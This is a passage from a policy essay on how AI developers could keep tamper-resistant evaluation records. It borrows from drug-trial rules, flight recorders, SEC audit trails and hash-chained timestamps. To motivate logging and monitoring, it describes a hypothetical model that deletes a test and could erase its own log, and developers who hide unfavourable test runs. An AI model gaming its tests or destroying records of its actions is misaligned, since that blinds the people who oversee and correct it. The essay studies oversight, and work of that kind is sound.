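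Source records provide a check on the data in a sponsor's database. The doctors who run a trial must keep their own case histories, including consent forms and hospital charts, and an FDA inspector can compare a patient's chart at the hospital with the number in the database. To falsify that number undetected, someone would have to alter records in both organisations. The doctors and the sponsor must generally keep their records for two years after FDA approves the drug for the use they tested, or for two years after the research stops if the drug is never approved for that use. A drug can stay on sale for decades, so the records may be gone by the time someone questions the trial data.

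FDA also sets deadlines for reporting unexpected harm during a trial. A doctor who sees a serious adverse event, such as a death or hospital admission, must generally tell the sponsor immediately, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause. If the sponsor decides that there is a reasonable possibility the drug caused the event and that the reaction was unexpected, it must notify FDA and the other doctors in the trial within 15 calendar days of that decision. For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, it has seven days from first receiving the information.

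Before the trial, the sponsor gives doctors a brochure describing the drug's known and anticipated risks. Under these rules, a reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. An inspector can therefore check the sponsor's judgement against a document that already existed.

This arrangement fits AI anomaly reports better than a registry does, because nobody can plan an anomaly. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in September 2026, employees flag cases and other employees decide which ones count. In a drug trial, the doctor who reports an event keeps a record of it and usually works for a different organisation from the one that assesses it. If the sponsor dismisses the event, an inspector can still find it in the hospital's files. An AI developer could also borrow the idea of the brochure and list, before testing starts, the misbehaviour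 it expects from a model.

### A timestamp without a registry

In *How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science*, Irving and Holden (2016) proposed a way to show that a trial protocol existed by a certain date without relying on a registry. They saved a trial's protocol as a plain text file, computed its SHA-256 hash, used the hash to generate a Bitcoin address, and made a small payment to that address. The blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, recorded the payment and its approximate time. Anyone with the same file can generate the same address and find the payment. Benjamin Carlisle had described a very similar method in a 2014 blog post.

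Timestamping a protocol on a blockchain is cheap, and no single organisation can backdate the record. However, a sponsor could still switch outcomes by timestamping ten protocols, each with a different primary outcome, and later revealing only the one that matched the best result. Any commitment that can be made repeatedly has this weakness. Nothing would connect the other nine payments in the ledger to the trial, whereas ten entries for one trial on ClinicalTrials.gov would be public from the start and searchable by sponsor. The blockchain method also depends on somebody keeping the exact file, since even a different line break changes the hash. A registry is still needed to list the trials, though a timestamp can protect a confidential attachment to an entry.

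### Preregistering AI evaluations

That list is the most useful thing AI developers could take from medicine. Before testing the invented model M on its 200 hacking tasks, the developer could file a plan with an outside body, naming the version of M, the settings, the number of runs, how crashed runs would be treated and the threshold of 40 tasks for extra safeguards. If the plan promised five runs and the system card gave one score, readers would know to ask for the other four. If M scored 43 and the developer then raised the threshold to 45, the earlier version of the plan would show the change. The plan could stay confidential until release, provided the outside body published the plan's existence and date.

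However, a plan's filing date is weaker evidence in AI than in medicine that the plan came before the results. A drug company cannot quietly treat 400 patients, look at the results, register the trial and treat 400 more, because a trial takes hospitals, doctors and years of work. An AI developer may be able to run M's test five times in an afternoon, file a plan the next morning, and present a sixth run as the planned one. Preregistration would bind such a developer only if software outside its control logged every run, or if an outsider held the test questions until the plan was on file.

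Models also change far more often than drugs do. A developer may test many versions during training, and a separate filing for each would give readers too much to review. A standing plan that specifies which versions the developer will test, and at what stages, seems more workable. The developer would date and explain any departure from the plan.

Even careful researchers may depart far from their plans. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how testing choices affect the ranking of prediction systems, proposes that researchers register the terms of an evaluation before running it, log every amendment and keep negative results. Its own project logged 147 amendments and had to halt and redo four defective launches. Nothing suggests bad faith, and the paper discloses the amendments that affect its hypotheses where they matter. But someone has to decide which amendments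 those are, and a developer under commercial pressure might be less candid about it.

Other proposals are at an early stage. The reporting template from Reuel and colleagues covers whether a public, timestamped plan existed before anyone built the evaluation, and whether that plan stated the intended claims, the methods and the rules for choosing or excluding tasks. Their survey found no published result with a link to such a plan. Carro, Hernández-Orallo and others have drafted PREP-eval, a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed it as forthcoming.

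*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way around the problem of secret trial runs. The researchers first tried 11 configurations of their method on 14 existing language models. On 25 March 2026 they preregistered a full protocol, including rules for which future models would qualify. They then applied it to six models released afterwards. The first to qualify, Grok 4.20, served as the confirmatory test, and the other five were used to check whether the result held up.

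The researchers could not have tried out their tests on those six models, because the models were not yet available to them. A developer can try out tests on its own model for months before release, so the method does not constrain its tests. The method could work for an outside evaluator who files a plan before getting access to the model.

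## Flight recorders and flight data programmes

A registry works for planned studies, but accidents are unplanned, so aviation relies on machines that record every flight. Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The crew does not choose what either one records, so a pilot cannot leave out an embarrassing moment the way a drug company could leave out a failed trial.

### What the recorders hold

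The data recorder stores readings from the aircraft's sensors and controls. US rules list 88 kinds of reading for airliners built after August 2002, including altitude, heading, engine power and the positions of the controls. The recorder records airspeed once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second, and must keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

The voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' microphones and from another one, usually mounted on the panel above them. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators can use the recording to estimate engine speed from the background noise, pick out a stall warning or the landing gear moving, and follow what the pilots told each other and air traffic control.

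Both recorders write in a loop, so once the memory is full, new data replace the oldest. The first voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and US rules later required two hours. A crash that cuts the power also stops the loop, which preserves the last two hours. After a safe landing, the recorder keeps running while the aircraft has power, so somebody has to stop it to preserve the recording, usually by pulling a circuit breaker.

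The memory sits in an armoured case. To meet ED-112A, the specification behind current approvals, the case must protect the memory from a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity lasting 6.5 milliseconds. It must also withstand the impact of a 227-kilogram weight, fitted with a steel spike and dropped from three metres, five minutes of crushing at about 22 kilonewtons, an hour of fire at 1,100°C, ten hours at 260°C, and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres.

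A pilot can still stop the recording in flight by pulling the circuit breaker, and many voice recorders have a button that erases everything when the aircraft is on the ground with its parking brake set. The main safeguard is custody. After an accident or a listed serious incident, the US operator must preserve the wreckage, the recordings and all records about the aircraft and crew until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal reports and memos about the event. The NTSB reads the recorders in its own laboratory and can compare them with radar data and air traffic control's recordings, which the airline does not hold.

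### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The voice recorder from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was undamaged but held nothing from the flight. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about 80 minutes after the plug came off, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour. Under Alaska's manual, the crew should have pulled the recorder's circuit breakers as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure, but they did not, and maintenance staff arrived too late. Because the recorder kept only the most recent two hours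 of audio, pulling the breakers within an hour and a half of landing would have saved the sound of the blowout.

The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to reach each other over the interphone and failed. Because the recording was lost, NTSB could not establish whether noise was the only reason or whether equipment, procedures or training had contributed, so it did not know which of these to recommend changing. Alaska has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers partly responsible for stopping the recorder.

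Airlines had been losing recordings this way for decades. In 2002 the NTSB recommended that operators add switching off the recorder to their checklists, and the FAA advised them to do so the following year. Yet the NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that overwriting hampered. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Often nobody is hurt and the aircraft takes off again, so the recorder overwrites the evidence.

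Flight 1282 also involved a missing record. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory removed the four bolts holding the plug in place and opened it so that a supplier's staff could redo five faulty rivets next to it. Boeing's process called for a removal record, which would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and required an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. Somebody closed the plug without the bolts on an evening when no member of the door team was on duty, and insulation soon covered the gap. The inspector who signed off the area checked the problems on file, which did not include the missing bolts.

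Investigators reconstructed part of what happened from records that Boeing kept for other purposes. In a work-tracking system, they found a 17 September entry that a removal record had to come first, and an entry from seven the next morning that a mechanic was opening the door. Badge logs showed that the door team's manager and four of its members were at the fuselage that morning. None of the workers who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened the plug. Security-camera footage might have shown who did, but Boeing's system had recorded over it, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in March 2024.

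Boeing's instruction on when to record a removal ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than directions. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. The NTSB found no need to assume a cover-up to explain the missing record. An AI developer that wants engineers to write down odd behaviour should therefore pay attention to the length of its reporting instructions.

### Jeju Air flight 2216

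On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan airport in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders had stopped at 08:58:50, according to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025). The crew declared an emergency for a bird strike six seconds later, and the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57. The recorders therefore missed the last four minutes and seven seconds before impact, including the whole emergency.

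The recorders normally ran on power from the engines, and both engines contained bird remains. A backup battery for the voice recorder would probably have helped. The Korea Times' *Jeju Air crash investigation hits major snag* (2025) relays reports that this aircraft had none, and says such a battery lasts more than nine minutes, over twice the length of the missing recording. South Korea had required these batteries since 2018, but only on aircraft introduced from that year, and Jeju had leased this one in 2017. The battery would not have saved the flight data, since the sensors lose power too.

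A longer recording loop would have made no difference in the Jeju Air crash, because the emergency apparently also cut the recorders' power. Insurance Journal's *A Year On, Jeju Air Crash Report Delayed* (2025) reports that investigators later said the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine. There is no recording of how the crew handled the minutes that followed.

The investigation has also been slow. The board missed the one-year deadline for a progress report, and by late August 2026 it had still not announced a formal cause. Relatives of the dead questioned the board's credibility, with some reason, because it belonged to the transport ministry at the time of the crash. Police are now seeking charges against seven ministry officials over statements that antenna structures at the airport complied with the regulations (Associated Press, via 95.5 WSB, *South Korean police seek indictments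 of 7 transport ministry officials*, 2026). Delays are common elsewhere too, and half of international accident investigations have no final report (Ryan, *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*, 2026).

### From two hours to 25

The NTSB began asking for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft waiting there. The recorder had overwritten the approach before the airline's managers learned how serious it was. International standards and European rules already required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built from January 2021.

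The United States followed in stages. A 2024 act of Congress required the longer recorders on airliners built from 16 May 2025 and gave operators until May 2030 to replace the older units on existing airliners. FAA's rule of 2 February 2026 extends the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. Those of 27,000 kilograms or more with fewer than 30 seats must comply if built from February 2027, and lighter ones if built from February 2029. FAA's *InFO 26013* (2026) repeated the 2027 date to operators in August.

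The rule does not apply to existing aircraft. The FAA estimated that a longer recorder would add at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft, but that replacing the recorder on an existing one would cost about $25,000, or roughly $580 million for the 23,273 aircraft it counted. The aircraft on flight 1282 will therefore get a 25-hour recorder under the 2024 act.

Pilots' unions objected to 25-hour recorders on privacy grounds. A two-hour recorder mostly holds the flight under investigation, while a 25-hour recorder also holds earlier, unrelated flights, sometimes with other crews. Unions and individual pilots feared leaks, discipline and lawsuits. Some also argued that pilots who expect their employer to hear them will say less to each other, which could cause accidents.

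FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using the recordings for fines or for action against a pilot's licence, and that their value to investigators outweighs the privacy concerns. This answers the worry about FAA but not the one about employers. After FAA returns a recorder to an airline, it has no jurisdiction over what the airline does with the contents, and it told pilots to raise the matter with the operators. FAA also did not address the claim that pilots would censor themselves.

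### Routine monitoring and near-miss reports

Most of the data that recorders capture comes from flights on which nothing went wrong, and airlines use it for flight data monitoring. An airline copies the data from a quick access recorder, a second device that is easier to reach and has no crash protection. Software then flags flights that exceed set limits, for example on speed during the approach. In the US, usually only a gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, can link a flagged flight to its crew and ask them what happened. International standards require such programmes for large airliners, while US airlines run them voluntarily. The FAA has agreed not to use the data for penalties unless the conduct was criminal or deliberate.

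Routine data can also show how an accident developed. No FAA rule required the quick access recorder on flight 1282, but it held data from the accident flight and the eight flights before it. Boeing engineers used 106,008 acceleration readings from those flights to study how an unbolted plug could have stayed on for 154 flights while gradually moving upwards.

Sensors cannot detect that a pilot misread a chart or nearly turned the wrong way, so an airline learns of these errors only if somebody reports them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

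The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975 but soon concluded that pilots would be more willing to report to someone who could not punish them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes the event on a form with a detachable strip for their name. NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and mail it back as proof of the report. They keep no copy of the name, so NASA can no longer trace the report to anyone.

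That strip can protect the pilot from a fine or suspension. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not impose either penalty if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of qualification.

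The NASA scheme's protection should lead pilots to report more. A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude and corrects the mistake may be the only person who knows. Without protection, reporting it risks a suspension and brings the pilot nothing. The scheme removes most of that risk and makes reporting beneficial if a controller noticed the mistake.

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg (2003), who worked for the Danish air traffic control company, reported that controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. Most of the increase must be events that controllers had previously kept to themselves or had not thought worth reporting, because errors cannot have become 60 times as common in a year. But the law also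 made it an offence not to report, so protection cannot explain the whole increase.

Even a large number of reports does not measure how often things go wrong. The NASA scheme probably attracts more reports of mistakes that someone else could have noticed, because those are the ones for which a pilot may need the strip as proof of having reported. The reports are therefore more useful for identifying types of mistake than for estimating how often each type occurs.

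### Protection and blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, states that the purpose of accident investigations is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries must not release cockpit recordings or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. This exception can allow prosecutors to use the material. The Independent Pilots Association, a US union, told the FAA that some countries use voice recordings to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to the annex.

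The rules that protect reports and recordings largely prevent individuals from using that protection to get away with wrongdoing. They don't cover crimes or deliberate violations, and although they restrict the use of a report or recording, anyone who finds the underlying facts elsewhere can still use them. The South Korean police, for example, built their case on official statements about the airport, which no recorder rule protects.

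The objection is stronger for companies. A firm that promptly discloses its own violation to the FAA and fixes it can generally avoid a fine. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing made nine voluntary disclosures involving the same removals process that failed on the flight 1282 aircraft, and the FAA opened seven compliance actions of its own. The NTSB found that the FAA had accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time and that the problems continued. The disclosures gave the FAA the information it needed, but neither it nor Boeing found an effective fix. A protected report needs a follow-up checked by someone outside the company, and protection should end when the same fault keeps recurring.

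An AI developer's staff would need a different kind of protection than pilots have. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA controls. An engineer who reports that M deleted a test has no licence to lose and is more likely to worry about the employer, especially after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. Immunity from a regulator would do little for that engineer. Sending the report to an outside body that removes the name would help more, but if only five people saw the deleted test, a manager could still guess who reported it.

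### Flight recorders for AI

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017. Every robot or autonomous system would carry a device that continuously records its sensor data and relevant internal state, so that investigators could find out how it came to hurt someone. Gregory Falco and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, included such audit trails in a wider scheme for highly automated systems. Developers would assess risks before deployment, systems would keep an audit trail while operating, and independent auditors would check the risk assessments, the audit trails and compliance with local rules.

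Both proposals suit a delivery robot or a driverless car better than they suit a language model under test, because a collision has a time and a place and the machine involved can carry the recorder. The proposals also focus on systems in use, whereas much of the evidence about M comes from before its release.

A recorder for those tests would be software that saves the full transcript and the model version whenever anyone runs M, even if the run crashes or someone stops it. Neither the team running the tests nor M itself should be able to switch it off. M has already deleted a test, and it could delete its own log too if it had the same access to it. Keeping the log on a separate machine would deal with this and also avoid the Jeju problem, in which one failure apparently disabled both the aircraft and its recorders.

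Automatic logging would have recorded M deleting the test even if the engineer had said nothing, but it would not have alerted anyone. An unread entry among millions of lines of transcript is little better than no entry. Developers would need their own version of flight data monitoring, with software that flags deleted tests, unexpected use of passwords or attempts to reach the internet, and a person who reviews the flagged runs.

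Unlike crash investigators, AI developers who have kept the exact version of M, its settings and the inputs can repeat the episode a hundred times and see how often M deletes the test. The reruns may not match the original exactly, because a model's output is partly random and the websites or programs that M used may have changed. Developers therefore still need the original log to show what happened the first time.

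### What would count as an accident

Aviation's duty to preserve evidence depends on people recognising that something has happened. An event counts as an accident if it involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and operators must also report serious incidents listed in the rules. The overwritten recordings show that this arrangement works poorly when the aircraft lands safely and everyone goes back to work. Most events an AI developer would want to investigate are similar, in that they cause no obvious harm and work continues as normal.

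The withdrawal of a model is the clearest candidate for a trigger to preserve records. If this trigger had applied when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, the company would have had to keep everything connected with the release, including any notes its testers made about their misgivings, the A/B test results and the messages in which managers approved the launch. Another trigger could be a duty to notify a government, based on the incident definitions in state AI laws. Neither trigger would have applied to Llama 4, because nothing malfunctioned and the dispute was about a score. To cover such cases, a credible public challenge to a published result would also have to be a trigger.

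These triggers all come late. On the German wiki, 103 days passed between the first post by OpenAI's agents and the outsiders' report. A developer that deleted its logs after 90 days and preserved none until a public complaint would have lost the record of the first posts. When visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the wiki, four weeks after the first post, even logs kept for only 30 days would still have held almost everything. An internal trigger could have saved the logs then, if the people who noticed the posts had the power to use it.

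An anomaly report is the best internal trigger, because it comes from the person who first sees something odd. Filing one could automatically lock the transcript, the settings and that version of the model, without a manager's approval. Many reports would be trivial, so the lock should cover only the runs concerned and expire unless a reviewer extends it. The reviewer should work outside the team that built the model, for the same reason that Alaska Airlines no longer relies on pilots alone to pull the recorder's circuit breaker.

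For tests before release, a developer could avoid most of this difficulty by not recording on a loop. If one attempt at one of M's 200 tasks fills a megabyte, five complete runs take up a gigabyte, which costs almost nothing to keep for ten years. Long tests with many agents would need far more space, but storing them would still cost little compared with running them. Conversations with the public are harder to keep because there are so many and they contain people's private affairs. A developer has good reasons to delete these by default, so which ones are kept depends on the trigger it chooses.

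## Broker-dealer records under US securities rules

US broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, must keep their business records whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the duty does not depend on somebody noticing an incident in time. It comes from Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. The rule dates from 1948. It now also requires firms to store electronic records so that nobody can change one unnoticed.

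### What a broker keeps, and for how long

The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets different retention periods for different records. These are some of them:

| Record | Retention period |
|---|---|
| Daily records of trades and cash | Six years |
| Business messages, internal memos, contracts, internal audit papers | Three years |
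| Terms of a customer's account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that look for unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months |
| Board minutes and articles of incorporation | The life of the firm and any successor |

A firm that leaves the business must still keep its old records until their retention periods end. Some periods start only when a record goes out of use, so a firm that uses a compliance manual for 12 years has to keep it for 15.

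### Write-once storage and the audit trail

Before the SEC (2022) amended the rule, brokers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). The agency clarified in 2003 that this did not require optical disks. Brokers could combine hardware and software to block overwriting during the retention period, and from 2019 they could use software alone.

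A broker's working system changes with every trade, but a WORM archive holds snapshots, so some firms ran a separate archive only to satisfy the rule. The SEC's staff usually took records from the working system, which was easier to search, and asked for the WORM copy only when they suspected someone had altered a record.

Since 2023, brokers have had the alternative of using an audit trail. A broker may keep its records in the working system if that system logs every change and deletion, the time it was made, and the person responsible, if any. The system must also be able to re-create the original record. If a clerk changes a customer's order from 500 shares to 5,000, the firm must be able to show an inspector the order for 500.

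Some commenters had asked for a looser rule like that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, which requires only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a testable outcome. An inspector can ask a firm for the original of a changed record and see whether the firm produces it, but experts could argue at length about whether the firm's controls are appropriate.

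The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as WORM does. But as in drug trials, a system administrator may be able to edit the trail as well as the records. The rule requires the trail to be secure but doesn't require an outsider to hold a copy or a hash of it. Software-only WORM has a similar weakness if an administrator can bypass the software. Cryptographic logs that outsiders can check depend less on the honesty of whoever runs them.

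The audit trail also covers only final records. One commenter asked when the trail had to begin, citing a draft blotter (daily list of trades) that never becomes an official record of the firm. The SEC replied that the requirement applies to the finished daily blotter, not to each version the system produces as trades come in, and deleted a phrase about "interim iterations" from its proposal to make this clear. Excluding drafts loses little evidence, because the finished blotter must still list every trade made that day.

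### If the firm does not hand over the records

Someone must sign an undertaking, a written promise to regulators, so that they can get access to a firm's electronic records. The signatory promises to give regulators the information they need to access the records, and to take reasonable steps to download the records if the firm fails to do so.

The signatory used to be an outside party with its own access to the system. The SEC proposed giving the job to a senior officer of the firm, after firms complained that outside access exposed them to leaks and hacking. A supplier of the outside service objected that regulators would lose an independent route to the records. The supplier had a commercial interest, but its objection is sound. The SEC let each firm choose between an outside party and an executive. The executive may name up to two deputies and three technical specialists, but remains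 responsible.

An executive's promise helps if the firm has lost a password or bungled an export, and it gives the regulator a named person to pursue. It helps much less if the firm's leaders have decided to withhold the records, because the executive is one of them.

Companies that store records for brokers have to give a separate undertaking. Traditionally they promised to provide complete copies to the SEC on request. Cloud providers said they could not promise this because brokers usually encrypt the files and only the brokers can open them. The SEC did not exempt cloud providers, because they can still cut off access to the files. Instead it wrote a narrower undertaking, in which the provider agrees to help as far as it can and not to obstruct an examination. In its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association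 (SIFMA), a trade group, asks the SEC to drop the cloud undertaking.

### Messages that never reached the archive

All these safeguards apply only to records that enter the system. In December 2021 the SEC began a series of cases about business messages that firms had not kept. Employees had sent them from their own phones, by text or on apps such as WhatsApp. Regulators call these messages "off-channel".

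JPMorgan was the first firm fined in the SEC's campaign against off-channel messaging. IQ-EQ's *Roundup* records that the bank admitted widespread failures and agreed on 17 December 2021 to pay the SEC $125 million. In September 2022 the SEC announced $1.1 billion in penalties against 15 broker-dealers and an affiliated investment adviser, and the CFTC announced another $710 million against 11 institutions. The firms the SEC fined had failed to keep the "substantial majority" of their off-channel messages, according to ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022). On 13 January 2025 the SEC announced charges against nine advisers and three broker-dealers, which paid a total of $63.1 million. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* said this might be the end of the campaign, as it proved to be.

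The SEC's results for fiscal year 2024, quoted in BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*, put the total since December 2021 at more than 100 firms and more than $2 billion in penalties. A later SEC release, included in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), gives 95 actions and $2.3 billion since fiscal year 2022. The counts are compatible because one action can cover several firms. Compliance Week put the total at nearly $3.6 billion with the CFTC's penalties included, and reported that firms also had to hire independent consultants to review how they kept such messages.

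By the time of the later release, the SEC had new leadership, and it used the release to criticise the campaign as well as count its cases. It wrote that the off-channel cases, along with some others about crypto firms and the definition of a dealer, had "identified no direct investor harm". King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration* quotes a further passage that calls them "a misallocation of Commission resources" and blames a bias towards bringing many cases. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, reportedly described the agency's handling of the matter as "not the way a regulator should act" (quoted in AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*). The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, complained of "vastly disproportionate penalties" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

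The remark about investor harm proves less than it seems to, because if a firm has not kept most of the messages, an investigator has a poor chance of finding out whether any of them cheated a customer. The complaint about the size of the penalties is more persuasive, because many of the cases involved no other substantive violation. The Futures & Derivatives Law Report (2025) quotes a defence of the campaign, that its best result was to change how the industry behaves. That is plausible, since a bank has a strong reason to police its employees' phones after its competitors have paid nine-figure fines.

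The rule may soon change. In July 2026 its audit-trail clause still had the wording of 2022, but the SEC had scheduled two proposals on recordkeeping for October. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), one would clarify or remove the test for which messages a broker must keep, which is whether they relate to its "business as such". The SEC appears not to have published either proposal by early December. SIFMA has pressed for a narrower duty and claims that firms now keep far too much. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) bases this claim on what it calls "small informal surveys" of the firms that would benefit.

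An AI developer has more control over its model than a bank has over its traders' phones. The invented model M runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can put logging software between M and everyone who uses it. But this software would record only M's transcripts. A tester who thinks M's results look too good may say so in a private chat, and a manager may reply there too. The developer could then have a perfect archive of M's 200 tasks with no record of those doubts. Archiving the chat tools that staff already use would probably capture more of these exchanges than a special form would, but it would also make staff somewhat less candid.

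### Auditors' papers after Enron

Securities law has a more direct safeguard against the loss of awkward opinions, but it applies to outside auditors. In late 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron, an energy company whose accounts the SEC was investigating. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it a crime for auditors of listed companies to knowingly destroy their working papers during a set period. The SEC's rules under the act require auditors to keep these papers for seven years, including any that conflict with the auditor's final conclusions on significant matters.

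Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep internal audit papers for three years but, unlike the rule for auditors, has no clause about keeping evidence that conflicts with their conclusions. AI developers would benefit from such a clause. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update against the instincts of some of its testers. A duty like the auditors' would have required OpenAI to keep any notes in which those testers disagreed with the decision, though it would not have required the testers to write any.

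### Adapting the rule to AI tests

The most useful part to copy is the requirement that the system can re-create an original record. If somebody corrects M's score from 41 to 31 after finding a bug in the grader, the developer should be able to produce the original score, the time of the correction and the identity of the person or program that made it. Inspectors could check this with a few requests. The developer could run the audit trail in its ordinary testing software, without a separate archive. To guard against tampering by its own administrators, it could put the trail in write-once storage or give the hashes to an outsider.

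The broker rules also suggest that retention periods are better counted from a model's withdrawal than from the date of a test. A developer could keep M's records for, say, six years after it withdraws M, as brokers keep the terms of an account for six years after it closes. That would avoid the gap in drug trials, where the retention period can end while the drug is still on sale.

Limiting the requirement to final records would be a mistake in AI. A broker cannot dismiss four of the day's five trades as drafts, but a developer could run M's test five times, dismiss the first four as trial runs, and preserve only the fifth. The audit trail would then protect the reported score but contain no record of the other four. For test records, the duty has to begin when a run starts.

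Under the undertaking, an outside party with access to M's transcripts could thwart an attempt to withhold them. But this arrangement would also give hackers a second place to look for dangerous transcripts. As a compromise, the outsider could hold an encrypted copy while someone else, such as a court or a second company, holds the key.

The SEC estimated what brokers would pay to build and run such systems. The last column adds ten years of running costs to the cost of building the system:

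| System | To build | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORM, large firm | $10 million | $1.2 million | $22 million |
| Audit trail, large firm | $1 million | $120,000 | $2.2 million |
| Backup, large firm | $250,000 | $30,000 | $550,000 |
| Audit trail, small firm | $100,000 | $12,000 | $220,000 |
| Backup, small firm | $25,000 | $3,000 | $55,000 |

On these figures, a large firm would spend $2.75 million over ten years on an audit trail with a backup. An outside party's undertaking would add less than $5,000 a year.

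The estimates are rough. The estimated cost of an audit trail for a large firm is exactly a tenth of the cost of WORM, and the estimate for a small firm is exactly a tenth of that for a large one. The WORM figures came from the securities industry, which had a reason to overstate them because it was petitioning the SEC to relax the WORM requirement. The SEC also counted any broker with at least $10 million in assets as large, and the companies that train the most capable AI models are far bigger than that.

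However, much of the spending might not be extra. The SEC expected only about 100 brokers to build a new audit-trail system. It estimated that most large firms already had one or could adapt their existing systems, and that most small firms would keep using their WORM systems, microfilm or paper. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) adds that any prudent business would keep most of these records anyway. An AI developer likewise needs its transcripts to debug its tests. Its additional costs would come mainly from securing dangerous transcripts, storing very long runs and paying people to answer inspectors' requests, and the SEC's figures for brokers are a poor guide to those costs.

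## Certificate Transparency and append-only logs

A broker's audit trail depends on the honesty of whoever administers it, because the SEC does not require an outsider to hold a copy or a hash. Cryptographers have worked on this weakness since about 1990. The best-known result is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where anyone can look up which companies have vouched for a website's identity.

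### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. A scientist writes dated entries in order on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves no page blank, which makes it hard to insert an entry later. Digital files lack this physical protection. A timestamping service can sign a file's hash together with the date, but a dishonest service can sign any date.

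They made each timestamp depend on the one before. Suppose a client makes the 500th request. The service signs a certificate containing the number 500, the time, the client's identity, the hash of the client's document and the main details of certificate 499, including a hash of that certificate's own link to 498. After the next request arrives, the service tells client 500 who made it. Anyone who doubts timestamp 500 can ask client 501 for the next certificate, which must contain the hash of client 500's document. They can also continue the check forward to client 502 or back to client 499.

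The service can't backdate a document to March, because other clients already hold the March certificates and the document's hash isn't in them. It can't postdate one either, because it doesn't yet have the requests that will come just before the later date. It could still invent a chain of false clients long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

Without the clients and dates, this is a hash chain:

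hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together. Each hash covers the whole history up to that point, so changing entry 3 changes every hash from the third onwards.

Haber and Stornetta point out that a timestamp can also show that an event did not happen earlier, if the stamping is part of the event. A telephone switch, for example, could require linking information from the last call before it connects the next one. Testing software for the invented model M could likewise require the hash of run 11 before it starts run 12. As long as an outsider received each hash promptly, the developer couldn't later insert a run between the two or remove one.

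### Entries made before a break-in

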